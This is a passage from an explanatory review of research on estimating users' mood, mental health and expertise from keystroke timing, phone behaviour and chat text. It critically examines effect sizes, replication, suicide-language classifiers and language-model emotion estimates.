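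The most important difference is probably that Future Proofing could only compare pupils with each other. A pupil who had slowed down during a bad month might still type faster than most of the class.

The adolescent study, with 934 participants, was large enough to show that the correlation is weak. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.07 runs from about 0.01 to 0.13, and even a correlation of 0.13 would account for less than 2% of the variation. An operator is therefore unlikely to learn much about a new teenage user's mental health from the timing of a few minutes of typing.

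### Is slower movement the cause?

Researchers often attribute links between depression and typing to psychomotor change, in which some depressed people move and think more slowly while others become restless. *Tapping into truth* (Braund, Bal and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on 895 pupils from the same Future Proofing cohort. It used the 30-second copying task and analysed the nine items of the depression questionnaire separately, including one on psychomotor symptoms.

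The psychomotor item was unrelated to typing speed or the number of keystrokes. But the item asks about both slowness and restlessness, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. Pupils who reported more problems with appetite typed faster (P = .048) and pressed more keys. A separate questionnaire on disordered eating gave similar results. Restlessness is common in anorexia, so the connection could be real, but the researchers had not predicted it and another group would need to confirm it.

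In the same analysis, these effects were small compared with ordinary differences between pupils. Boys typed more slowly than girls, and pupils who typed with only their right hand were slower than those who used both. Both differences were several times as large as the effect of one step on the four-point appetite item.

### Comparing patients with their own past

Mindstrong Health, an American company that treated people with serious mental illness by phone and video, had data better suited to following change. Its app recorded how patients used their phones, including the intervals between keystrokes, and asked about their symptoms every 60 days. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* (Yang, Knights and colleagues, 2023) analysed 982 symptom reports from 142 patients over a year. All four authors worked at the company.

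They split each measurement into the patient's own average and how far the patient departed from it before each report. Patients reported a more depressed mood after two weeks in which they had typed more slowly than usual for them (P = .047). Patients who typed slowly all the time did not report a more depressed mood than fast typists. Someone may always type slowly for reasons that have little to do with mood, such as age or lack of practice. Combining the two comparisons could therefore hide the effect. In these data, the correlation between depressed mood and the typing interval was 0.05 within people, −0.05 between people and −0.03 with the two combined.

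This fits the idea that a personal baseline helps, but the evidence here is weak. A correlation of 0.05 accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation. The researchers ran 20 tests (five measurements, two kinds of comparison and two symptoms). One would be expected to fall below P = .05 by chance, and three did. The result for typing was the closest to the threshold. The researchers also selected patients who answered the questionnaires regularly, so the results may not hold for people who stop responding when they are ill.

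Mindstrong's app no longer carries the company's name. A 2026 study of trauma survivors, Short, An and colleagues' *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma*, lists the software as "SonderMind; formerly Mindstrong". The study is also a large test of whether the company's measurements worked.

### Predicting recovery after trauma

Short and colleagues recruited patients at 27 American emergency departments, most of them after a car crash. The analysis includes 1,072 Android users who installed the app and completed the questionnaires. The researchers left out iPhone users, who could decline the keyboard recording. Participants were 40 years old on average, and just over half were Black, making the group more diverse than in most phone studies. Over eight weeks, the app recorded typing and scrolling in every app on the phone, and participants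 repeatedly answered short questionnaires on ten kinds of symptoms.

The software turned this activity into 943 variables. For each symptom, the researchers selected up to 50 variables that correlated most strongly with it, then split the data at random into two halves. They looked for associations in one half and checked them in the other. This is much better than using the same data for both steps, but they describe making the initial selection before the split, so they had already used the second half to pick the variables they later checked on it.

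People who typed more slowly reported more pain, with correlations of up to about 0.25. When the researchers looked at changes within a person, they found small correlations, no higher than 0.10, between typing and pain, sleep, fatigue, other physical symptoms and two symptoms of post-traumatic stress. No typing measure passed both steps for depression or anxiety.

Short and colleagues also tested whether the variables could predict whose symptoms would be worse after six months than in the first week. One of the better variables for pain flagged 44% of the people whose pain got worse, but also 39% of those whose pain did not. Across all symptoms, no variable flagged people who got worse at a rate more than nine percentage points higher than people who did not.

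Short and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the variables may be useful for screening, because most people the variables did not flag did not get worse. For this pain variable, the figure was 79%. But 77% of all participants avoided worsening pain, so a prediction that nobody would get worse, made without any phone data, would be right almost as often. The researchers accept that typing may not be enough alone and propose combining it with other measurements.

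### Why high scores and weak replications coexist

*Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression* (Ren, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of phone behaviour and depression, 14 of which measured keystrokes. Three studies reported AUCs between 0.89 and 0.98 for models that combined several keystroke measurements, which would be excellent for a screening test. But no single measurement, of typing or any other phone behaviour, consistently rose or fell with depression across studies. For example, some studies linked depression to slower typing, while another linked distress to faster typing.

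A model can score well even if no single measurement is reliable, because it may combine several. But small samples, repeated data from the same people and a wide choice of measurements can also produce high scores even when there is little to detect.

Significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate effects, because an estimate has to be large to reach statistical significance in a small sample. According to Braund and colleagues' 2023 paper, most earlier keystroke studies of mood had 25 participants or fewer. With 25 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.40 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.07, the size found in the adolescents, a study of 25 people could reach significance only by overestimating it more than fivefold. If researchers mostly publish significant results, most published correlations will be overestimates like this, and larger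 studies will seem to fail to replicate them.

Collecting thousands of typing sessions from a few people doesn't solve this problem, and can make it worse, because sessions from one person are not independent evidence about depression. Suppose a study has 20 people, half of them depressed throughout, and a researcher divides their sessions at random into training and test data. Software that matches a session to the right person 90% of the time, about as well as the software in the exam experiment, can look up whether that person was depressed. When it picks the wrong person, it will still be right about depression nearly half the time. If depression has no effect on typing, the software will still be about 95% accurate on the test data, but no better than chance on people it wasn't trained on. A high AUC can arise in the same way.

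Testing many measurements makes it more likely that some will correlate with symptoms by chance. In the adolescent study, five ways of timing keys and nine ways of summarizing each timing gave 45 measurements, and counts of various keys brought the total to 54. Comparing these with four questionnaires gave 216 possible correlations. If none were real, about 11 would still pass the 5% threshold by luck. Braund and colleagues corrected for this. A researcher who tried many measurements and reported only the successful ones would have an impressive result that the next study could not reproduce. Ren and colleagues found that studies also define measurements with the same name differently. Of the 74 studies, 22 reanalysed existing data, so there are fewer independent tests than studies.

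The best protection against all three problems is to test a finished model on new people, preferably people another team recruited. Kutcher and colleagues found that none of the predictive models for bipolar disorder in their review had been tested this way. Most of the 57 studies had 50 participants or fewer.

Even with better statistics, there may be no single typing sign of depression. Depression slows some people down and makes others restless, so it could have opposite effects on their typing. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which longer times between keystrokes were associated with a loss of pleasure and shorter times with irritability, though the study did not correct for multiple tests. Averaging over everyone with a high depression score would hide both effects.

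As in the office studies, a change in activity can also look like a change in mood. BiAffect did not record the text or the context, which protects privacy but makes the two hard to tell apart. Data may also go missing when they would be most useful. Kutcher and colleagues mention that, in their own work, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely to charge their devices and answer questions when their symptoms were mild.

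Building a separate model for each patient could account for some of these differences. Ren and colleagues describe an analysis of app and screen use that modeled five people separately and found significant relationships in four of them. The measurements involved and the direction of the relationships differed from person to person. If typing works the same way, the software would need many clinical ratings or self-reports from a patient, covering both good and bad periods, before it could interpret that patient's typing.

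## How well language models read feelings from text

Most of the keyboards in the phone studies discarded the text that users typed. A chatbot receives the text of every message, and a language model can comment on a user's mood from the first message, without any earlier mood ratings. If a user types "im ok", the model might reply that they sound a bit low. Whether that guess is correct depends on what it is supposed to match.

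Researchers distinguish the emotion an author felt, the emotion the author expressed in the text, and the emotion readers perceive in it. For example, a user who types "im ok" might feel miserable, want to sound fine, and strike a friend as annoyed. A model would have to answer "miserable" to be right about the user's mental state. The answer "fine" would match what the user meant to express, and "annoyed" would match the friend's reading.

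### Agreement with readers

Language models' ratings of emotion closely match people's. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had five models rate words and pictures that large groups of people had already rated. For example, the models rated how happy the word "respectful" is on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, often had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the average human rating. Correlations were weakest for arousal, ranging from 0.59 to 0.81.

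These items were single words and pictures, not messages, so the researchers had no author whose feelings they could check. An average of many people is also easier to match than any one of them, because individual quirks cancel out.

*GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small trial, shows how software can agree with readers of a message and still reveal little about its writer. For a month, 27 students practised mindfulness with one of two chatbots. Software scored the first and last message of each session from 0 (negative) to 10 (positive). On a sample of 68 messages, the software agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other (0.82 against 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

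By this measure, the students' messages became 4.3 points more positive during a session with one chatbot and 1.6 points with the other, a statistically significant difference. The students also rated their own mood before and after practice, on a scale with the same range. Those ratings rose by only 0.6 and 0.1 points, and the difference between the groups was not significant, though with so few students the trial could have missed a real one. In both groups, the messages became more positive by a much larger margin than the mood ratings did, perhaps because people open a session by describing a problem and close it by thanking the chatbot.

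Some tests of language models blur the distinction between what a person feels and what others judge them to feel. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes a story told by someone who has moved to a big city for work and feels like an outsider among colleagues. The model must pick which of 62 emotions best matches "the speaker's internal experience". Loneliness counts as the correct answer because expert annotators agreed on it. A perfect score would therefore show that a model interprets such stories as experts do.

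### When authors label their own posts

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well models identify the emotions that people say their own posts express. They asked 123 American social media users to upload some of their posts, 729 in total, and tick every emotion that each one expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the same screenshots of the posts and similar instructions. The researchers took a majority vote within each group of readers and among the models.

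They measured the match with two scores, F1 and Cohen's kappa. F1, which the office stress study also used, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either precision or recall is low. Precision is the share of a model's labels that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the model found. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each emotion, so a rare emotion such as grief counts as much as joy.

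Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. For example, authors might mark joy in 20 of 100 posts, and a model might also mark it in 20, 10 of them the same posts. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.5. The model and the authors agree on 80 posts (10 with joy and 70 without), but they would agree on 68 by chance, so kappa is only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

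The models read emotions from text better than people did, but neither did well. The models reached a macro F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for readers from the author's demographic group and 0.28 for other readers. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion.

The models did better because they found more of the emotions that authors had marked. Their recall was 0.50, compared with 0.29 for the readers most like the author. When the models named an emotion, they were no more likely to be right than those readers, with a precision of 0.38 for both. Voting may explain part of the gap in recall, because a label needed a majority to count and the models agreed with one another more than people did.

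Posts with explicit words such as "happy" or "thank you" were easy to interpret. Others contained few clues. For example, one author introduced a pet dove by name and species, and ticked love, excitement and optimism. Replies taken from Reddit were hard to interpret without the rest of the discussion. Many authors ticked "neutral" for posts that looked emotional to everyone else. Li and colleagues suspect that some of the authors' labels were careless, but kept them because nobody else can verify what an author felt.

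The writers in this study marked what they thought a post expressed, which is not necessarily what they had felt. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked about both in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*. They collected 7,200 posts, each combining text and an image, from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland. Each writer recalled an event that had caused one of six emotions and supplied a post they had written about it. They reported the emotion they had felt during the event and the one they had expressed in the post. Three readers tried to reconstruct the writer's answers for each of 1,440 posts.

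Readers matched the author's expressed emotion with an F1 of 0.47, but matched each other with 0.57, so they can agree on an interpretation that the author would reject. A model trained on the authors' labels for the other posts scored 0.51. Qwen3-VL, a small general-purpose model without this training, scored 0.49. Random guessing among six equally common emotions would score about 0.17.

In about 10% of the posts, the main emotion the author expressed was not the main one they felt. The figure was 15% for posts expressing disgust but only 2% for posts expressing joy. On the mismatched posts, F1 dropped by 0.25 for readers and 0.21 for the model. Authors often left out negative feelings but rarely expressed feelings they didn't have. If chatbot users do the same, estimates based on their text will tend to make them seem happier than they are.

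### A newer model and people's own ratings

Models have improved considerably since 2024, and *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares a 2026 model's estimates with people's own ratings of their feelings at the time. For two weeks, 19 adults used a companion chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Several times a day, they described an event by typing or speaking, then rated their valence, arousal and sense of control on nine-point scales before the conversation began. The software transcribed speech, so the model made its estimates from the words alone.

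Across 1,093 sessions, the correlation between the model's estimates and the participants' ratings was 0.67 for valence, 0.54 for control and 0.24 for arousal. The estimates accounted for about 45% of the variation in valence but only 6% of the variation in arousal. A method that scores the emotional tone of individual words had a correlation of 0.32 for valence and almost zero for arousal.

The result for valence is far better than anything the office and phone studies obtained from keystroke timing. The conditions were favourable, though, because participants had been asked to describe emotional events to a program designed to help people deal with them. The correlation was also calculated across all the sessions together, so part of it could come from some participants being happier than others throughout. The sample was small, and the participants were aged 18 to 33, with none in psychiatric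 treatment.

The weak result for arousal matters because arousal separates anger from sadness and excitement from contentment. Eight participants said the chatbot recognized the general direction of a feeling but misjudged its strength. One explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad". People complain in strong language about things that barely upset them, and describe serious problems flatly. After the conversations, the model's estimates of arousal averaged 1.1 points below the participants' ratings, so it seems to have overestimated how much the conversations calmed people.

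Participants rated how well the chatbot understood them at 5 or more out of 7 in 96% of sessions. These ratings were almost unrelated to the size of the errors in the chatbot's estimates of their emotions, which participants never saw. They felt understood because the chatbot asked about the situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. A company therefore can't use customer satisfaction as evidence that its product estimates emotions accurately.

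### Evidence from speech

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether tone of voice could fill the gap in arousal, using speech rather than typing. They trained audio and text models on podcast segments that observers had labelled for emotion, and also tested off-the-shelf language models on transcripts. They compared the predictions with speakers' own ratings using a concordance correlation, which resembles an ordinary correlation but also penalizes predictions that are too high, too low or too bunched together.

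One of the two test sets contained 273 unscripted monologues. The audio model predicted observers' ratings of arousal fairly well (0.48), but its predictions were almost unrelated to the speakers' own ratings (0.03). For valence, most of the models scored about 0.3 against the speakers' ratings. The human observers did no better against the speakers' ratings, scoring −0.04 for arousal and 0.30 for valence. A model trained on observers' labels will probably repeat their mistakes.

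Results were better on the second test set, where actors performed conversations and rated themselves after watching the recordings. The audio model reached 0.53 for arousal and 0.42 for valence. But people watching themselves are partly observers, so this is an easier test of whether a model can detect what someone felt.

The models did best on statements that mattered personally to the speaker. Concordance for valence was about 0.6 to 0.8 for the most significant content, but near zero for the least significant content in the monologues. This suggests that a model might estimate someone's mood quite well from an account of a breakup but hardly at all from a request for a recipe. However, a language model judged which content was significant, and the same model made some of the best predictions, so it may have partly selected the passages that were easiest to interpret.

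### Ordinary messages over days and weeks

Most typing is more like sharing a recipe than describing a breakup. Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues (2022), in *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*, gave 60 Dutch-speaking young adults a phone keyboard that recorded their everyday typing. Participants received ten prompts a day for two weeks to rate emotions such as happiness, anger and stress. Software counted certain types of words, such as "I", negations and words for sadness, in what they typed within half an hour of each rating.

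On data held back from training, the word counts accounted for between 0 and 1% of the variation in each emotion. This test was lenient because the same people were in both the training and test data. Keystroke timing did no better than the word counts.

Participants also made voice recordings, and the words in these accounted for up to 10% of the variation in happiness, probably because participants were answering a question about what they had done and how it made them feel. People tend to mention their feelings when asked, but much less in messages about when to meet.

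Counting words is a crude method, and a current language model would probably read feelings more accurately from the same messages. In the companion study, the model's correlation for valence was twice that of the word scores. But no model can detect a feeling that didn't affect what the person wrote.

Very short answers are a particular problem. Harry, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text*, repeatedly asked 458 students over an academic year what concerned them most. The median answer was three words long, and "upcoming test" was typical. The researchers compared the answers with sleep and activity data from a ring the students wore. Some measures of emotional tone seemed to be related to sleep or activity, but none of these relationships remained significant after correction for the number of statistical tests. Sleep and activity are only indirect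 signs of how someone feels, so the study is better evidence of how little three words contain than of how well models interpret them.

### Depression and suicide risk

Results for depression look better when people write or speak for an assessment. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a 2026 review, describes several such studies. Lho and colleagues had a language model analyse sentences that hospital patients had completed. Without examples to learn from, the model had an AUC of 0.72 for depression and 0.73 for suicide risk. A classifier trained on numerical representations of the same text reached 0.84 for depression. In a study by Ohse and colleagues, a model's estimates of social anxiety from interviews correlated at 0.79 with a standard questionnaire.

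The review also covers personal diaries, which are closer to what people might tell a chatbot. In a study by Shin and colleagues, a model without special training detected 93% of the depressed cases. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on depressed and non-depressed cases, was 84%, so it must have classified roughly 76% of the non-depressed cases correctly. If the model worked equally well on chatbot messages and 5% of users were depressed, only about one in six of the users it flagged would be depressed.

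Suicidal language is rarer still. For *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) collected what teenagers typed on their phones, including messages and web searches. Trained raters labelled 171,468 entries from 22 participants at raised risk of suicide and found that 749, or 0.44%, were related to suicide. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, given a few examples, found 86% of these, but only 36% of the entries it flagged were related to suicide. A list of words and phrases the researchers compiled for teenagers also found 86%, and 57% of its flags were correct.

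In a younger group at lower risk, only 34 of 54,221 entries were related to suicide. The word list's F1 score fell from 0.68 to 0.40, largely because correct flags became rarer relative to false ones. The same problem affects any classifier that a chatbot company runs on all its users.

People who write about suicide also aren't always considering it. Raters examined all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in one group of 140 teenagers. Of the entries that were actually about suicide, about 20% were jokes or exaggerations, such as "missed the bus kms" (short for "kill myself"). Only about 15% were serious statements of the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. GPT-4o mini found 65% of the serious, current statements about the writer, and 34% of the entries it picked were correct.

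The raters' labels are only readers' impressions, but Bloom and colleagues also knew which teenagers had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Those teenagers made suicidal jokes no more often than the others, but they made serious statements about themselves much more often. The word list combined with GPT-4o mini separated the two groups better than the word list alone. In one cohort, the odds that the combined method flagged an entry were 2.7 times as high for teenagers with a history as for those without, compared with 1.3 times as high when the list was used alone. The model was therefore useful as a second filter, even though many of its individual decisions were wrong.

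GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and the researchers did not train it on teenagers' messages. A newer model would probably recognize more of the jokes. Some cases would stay ambiguous, because even the clinicians who coded the entries found it hard to judge intent without more context.

### People for whom the signals may fail

A good average can hide poor results for a minority. If depression is equally common in two groups that make up 85% and 15% of a sample, software that detects 80% of depressed people in the larger group but only 40% in the smaller one will still detect 74% overall.

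In the study by Li and colleagues, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race read the writer's feelings somewhat better than other readers, so background seems to affect how people express or interpret emotions. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race barely changed their scores. The study had too few posts from each demographic group to analyse how particular traits affected the results.

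In the study of teenagers, the word list flagged more entries from girls, sexual and gender minorities, White participants and younger adolescents. Bloom and colleagues can't yet tell whether these groups wrote about suicide more often or the list missed more of what the others wrote. They note that earlier research often found models less accurate for minoritized groups, which tend to be underrepresented in the data. Their list also contains only English terms, and teenagers' slang changes quickly. Some teenagers use coded words such as "sewerslide" to avoid detection.

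*Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies of emotion-tracking tools built on language models, found that participants were mostly young, educated and connected to a university. The tools may be much less accurate than the published scores suggest for users unlike these participants, such as an older person who rarely writes about feelings or someone writing in a second language.

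### What a long chat history adds

One reply to these results is that a chatbot doesn't have to rely on a single message. After months of conversation, it may have a record of the user's job, family, worries and sense of humour. This could help it recognize that someone who writes "kms" about a missed bus always talks that way.

Context helps both readers and models identify the emotion expressed in a post. Bagdon and colleagues asked readers to describe the event behind each post and compared their descriptions with the writer's. Readers' F1 for the expressed emotion was 0.34 in the quarter of cases where the descriptions differed most and 0.61 in the quarter where they were most similar. Models' F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.60 when they were trained and tested on the writer's description of the event instead of the post. A chat history that reveals what happened should therefore improve a model's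 estimates, although models were still often wrong even with the writer's description.

The strongest evidence on personal data comes from a study that recorded much more than chats. Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, followed 70 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour for 28 days. An app took a screenshot every five seconds while they used their phones, so it captured what they read as well as what they typed. Six times a day, participants received a short questionnaire about their suicidal thoughts at that moment. The researchers trained models to predict the answers from the previous two hours of screenshots.

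Models trained on the first 70% of each person's answers predicted the remaining 30% with an AUC of 0.83. A version that used only the text on the screen reached 0.79. For people who were not in the training data, the AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. A simple search for relevant words reached 0.62 on new people.

Part of the 0.83 may come from recognizing which participants often had suicidal thoughts, rather than from detecting when they had them. Jacobucci and colleagues recognize this problem and planned separate analyses to measure it. The personal models also needed an average of about 42 completed questionnaires from each participant. An ordinary chat history has no such answers, so it can show how a user usually writes but not how they felt at the time, unless they mentioned it.

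The companion study did collect such answers, but its chatbot still didn't become reliably more accurate. Quan and colleagues gave the model a summary of an interview with each participant, an example of an event with the participant's own ratings, and a daily summary of earlier conversations, including past errors and corrections. Over the 14 days, the model's error for valence did not fall by a statistically reliable amount. The study was short and the daily summary was limited to 150 words, so a model with access to months of complete conversations might do better.

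The participants also changed how they wrote. Their opening descriptions became about 3% shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter over the two weeks. One participant began to use milder words because the chatbot had exaggerated her feelings, and another learned to state emotions explicitly. When people adapt to a chatbot, their older messages become a less reliable guide to what their newer ones mean.

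A longer history also can't include what someone never writes. Bloom and colleagues examined flagged entries by hand for a group that included 99 teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Only 31 of those 99 typed anything during the study that the list caught and the raters classed as a reference to suicidal behaviour. Some of the others may have had nothing recent to report, but the researchers warn that a person can go through a suicidal crisis without typing about it. People who know their messages are monitored may also move to another app.

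Even an honest and detailed chat covers only part of a person's life. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 102 people talk to companion chatbots for a week and then stop for a week. They measured mood and depression with questionnaires because, in their view, text expresses emotions only weakly. Participants who started out more depressed, lonely or anxious tended to feel better while they were chatting, but for some of them depressive symptoms got worse in the week after they stopped, when there were no chats to analyze.

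## Giving a language model both the words and the timing

An operator that records keystrokes could add their timing to a chatbot's prompt as text, so that one model processes both the timing and the words. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, tried this to estimate how much a user knows about the subject of a question. Expertise is cognitive rather than emotional, but like an emotion, it can vary from one message to the next. A chatbot that estimates it correctly can adjust how technical its reply is.

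### From key presses to a tailored reply

ExPerT starts with a log of key events, each consisting of a character, an action (press or release) and a time. It groups the events by word and, for each word, measures how long each key was held and four intervals between successive keys: press to press, release to press, release to release, and press to release. The means and standard deviations of these five timings, plus the number of backspaces and the typing speed, give 12 features per word. Text that the user deleted before starting the final version goes into a separate group, as do presses of the arrow keys.

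The software then writes the features as plain text under each word. One participant asked about the symmetry elements of molecules. The text under "molecules" listed an average of 92 ms between key presses and no backspaces. Under "Explain", the first word of the question, it listed seven backspaces and an average of 4,109 ms, with a standard deviation of more than 21 seconds. One very long pause probably accounts for most of that average, but the prompt doesn't show what the person was doing during it.

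In the invented message "im ok", the four key presses after the space would probably all count towards "ok". The summary would then include one backspace and an average of about 567 ms between key presses. It would show the language model that the user deleted something, but not that the deleted character was an "s".

The prompt also contains ten of the same user's other questions, each with its keystroke summary and the level of expertise the user reported for it. The levels are novice (1), beginner (2), intermediate (3), proficient (4) and expert (5). Following a fixed procedure, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, first estimates the user's usual level from the ten examples. It then adjusts this estimate based on the new question, normally by no more than one level. Asking for a definition usually lowers the estimate, while applying a concept to a difficult case can raise it. Finally, the model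 examines how the user typed the technical terms. Hesitations and corrections can lower the estimate, but smooth typing alone cannot raise it.

The model that writes the reply receives a second prompt, which contains the user's estimated level of expertise and a description of what such a person needs. Novices get simple, concrete explanations, and experts get dense, theoretical ones. The prompt includes an instruction never to mention the user's expertise, so that participants could not recognize the tailored replies. In a commercial product, the same instruction would hide the estimate from the user.

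### How much the timing helped

Park and colleagues recruited 40 students, who spent 25 minutes on each of three research tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. Before sending a question, the students rated their familiarity with its topic. These ratings were somewhat related to what they knew. In a nine-question quiz after the tasks, students who considered themselves proficient or expert averaged more than 7, while those who considered themselves novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8.

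The study produced 1,270 questions. The main score is the mean absolute error, the average number of levels between the estimate and the user's own rating. For example, rating a self-rated novice as intermediate is an error of 2.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| In-Dialogue Learning, an earlier method | 1.162 |
| Always answering "novice" (calculated from the label counts) | 0.947 |
| GPT-4.1 with timing only | 0.790 |
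| GPT-4.1 with words only | 0.488 |
| GPT-4.1 with words and timing | 0.398 |

The paper's main result is a 65.7% reduction in error, from 1.162 to 0.398, but 1.162 is easy to beat. Students rated themselves as novices for 651 questions, beginners for 245, intermediate for 209, proficient for 120 and expert for 45. A program that always answered "novice" would have an error of (245 × 1 + 209 × 2 + 120 × 3 + 45 × 4) / 1,270, or about 0.95. All four earlier methods in the comparison did worse. In-Dialogue Learning also ran on LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, so part of its disadvantage may come from the model rather than the method.

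Adding the timing to the words reduced the error by about 18%, or one level in every 11 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better with both than with either alone.

Even the 18% may not be entirely due to timing, because the instructions changed too. The words-only prompt included ten examples from the same user, but it did not tell the model to start from that user's usual level. Starting from that level could reduce the error by itself, since a student who feels like a novice in nine accounting questions will probably feel like one in the tenth.

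One result counts against this explanation. Park and colleagues replaced the word summaries with a raw list of timings for every key, apparently without changing the procedure, and the error was 0.483, almost the same as with words only. So the instructions alone don't guarantee a lower error, although the long lists of numbers may also have raised it. A cleaner test would keep the full instructions and compare real timings with timings shuffled between questions.

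A case from the paper shows how hard it is to tell what caused an improvement. A student who reported expert knowledge asked to be told everything about two methods of scheduling computer processes. From the words alone, GPT-4.1 classified the student as a novice, reasoning that people who ask for everything usually want an overview. Given the timing as well, it answered "expert" and cited the student's steady typing of the technical terms. But the prompt did not allow steady typing to raise an estimate. If the model followed its instructions, the high estimate must have come mainly from the ten examples, one of which it also cited.

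Examples from other users worked worse. Park and colleagues attribute this to differences in how people type, but other people's questions also contain no information about how much this user tends to know. To get the best accuracy, an operator would need each new user to rate several of their own questions, though it could instead ask them how much they know.

Asking users directly seems to work equally well. In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated three kinds of reply to 522 of their earlier questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Replies without adaptation averaged 3.59, replies adapted to the student's own rating 4.01, and replies adapted to ExPerT's estimate 3.98. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The larger improvement quoted in the abstract, from 3.71 to 4.36, came from replies adapted to the students' own ratings, not the software's estimates. The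 software's main benefit is therefore that users don't have to answer a question about themselves each time.

The laboratory conditions may have made the timing more useful than it would be elsewhere. Participants had printed instructions and could not paste text, and at least one novice's question repeated phrases from the instructions word for word. Slow typing with many corrections may partly reflect copying an unfamiliar phrase from paper, whereas an ordinary user could paste it.

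ExPerT also relies on a connection between particular words and what someone knows. If a student hesitates over "subsidiaries" but types everything else quickly, they may be unfamiliar with the term. Sadness has no comparable list of words to check, and a sad person might hesitate anywhere or not at all. So the result doesn't show that a language model can infer emotion from typing in the same way.

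### Adding timing to estimates of emotion

No one seems to have published a test of a language model that uses keystroke timings to judge the writer's emotion. Researchers have adapted language models to keystroke data, as in *TempCharBERT* (2024), but to recognize who is typing.

The closest study is *Towards Understanding Emotions for Engaged Mental Health Conversations* (Sim, Fortuno and Choo, 2024), in which 31 people each watched three short videos and discussed their reactions with a researcher by text chat. GPT-4 Turbo estimated valence, arousal and specific emotions from the conversation. A separate classifier did the same from keystroke timing and other typing features, such as punctuation and capital letters. A third set of models combined the two.

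The combination did better than text alone for valence, happiness, surprise, fear and anger, but the average gain in F1 was only 0.007. For arousal, sadness, disgust and neutral messages, text alone was as good or better. Sim and colleagues conclude that the keystrokes may have contributed very little.

However, the test put timing at a disadvantage. Two members of the research team, rather than the people who wrote the messages, decided the correct labels, so the keystroke classifier got no credit for detecting a feeling that the words concealed. The study also had too little data to build a baseline for each person, and the office studies suggest that such baselines are important.

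The combined models' high scores, such as an F1 of 0.985 for anger, are also hard to interpret. Accuracy equals recall for every emotion in the table, which suggests that the scores include correct "no anger" decisions as well as correct detections. If few messages expressed anger, a model could score almost as well by labeling every message "no anger".

A better test would have people rate their feelings just before they write, as the companion chatbot study did. The same model would then estimate those feelings from the text alone, from the text with its real timings, and from the text with timings taken from another of that person's messages. The estimates would have to be more accurate with the real timings than in either of the other conditions to show that the timings contain information about the person's current state that the words don't.

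### Whether the model gives the same answer twice

An estimate of someone's feelings is of little use if it changes each time the model processes the same message. This can happen because language models choose their output partly at random. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, measured this variation using 15 Polish customer-service calls divided into 552 segments. Three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) received the recordings and transcripts and scored each segment four times. The 213 measures ranged from word counts to emotion, politeness and personality.

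The researchers judged repeatability by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between segments rather than from differences between runs on the same segment. A value of 1 means that every run gives the same score. To calculate it, let MS_B measure the variation between segments and MS_W the variation between runs on the same segment, with k runs per segment:

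- for a single run, (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (k − 1) × MS_W)
- for the average of k runs, (MS_B − MS_W) / MS_B

For example, a model might score callers' frustration from 0 to 20. If the segments' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and repeated runs on one segment have a standard deviation of 2, MS_W is 2² = 4. With four runs per segment, MS_B is 4 × 3² + 4 = 40. The intraclass correlation is 36/52, or 0.69, for a single run and 36/40, or 0.90, for the average of four. As with typing sessions, averaging reduces only random variation.

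Krzemińska and colleagues counted reliability of at least 0.9 as excellent. For single runs, only 31 of the 213 measures reached that level with all three models. When the researchers averaged four runs, 89 did.

A measure can therefore be accurate enough for averages and still fail for one person at one moment. In the invented example, a caller whose score would average 10 over many runs could easily score from 6 to 14 in one run. If the company transfers callers to a supervisor when they score above 12, this caller has a 16% chance of a transfer from random variation alone. Over 400 callers, however, the random error in the average is only about 0.1 points, so the company could use the same scores to check whether callers were more frustrated this week than last, even though it couldn't rely on any single score.

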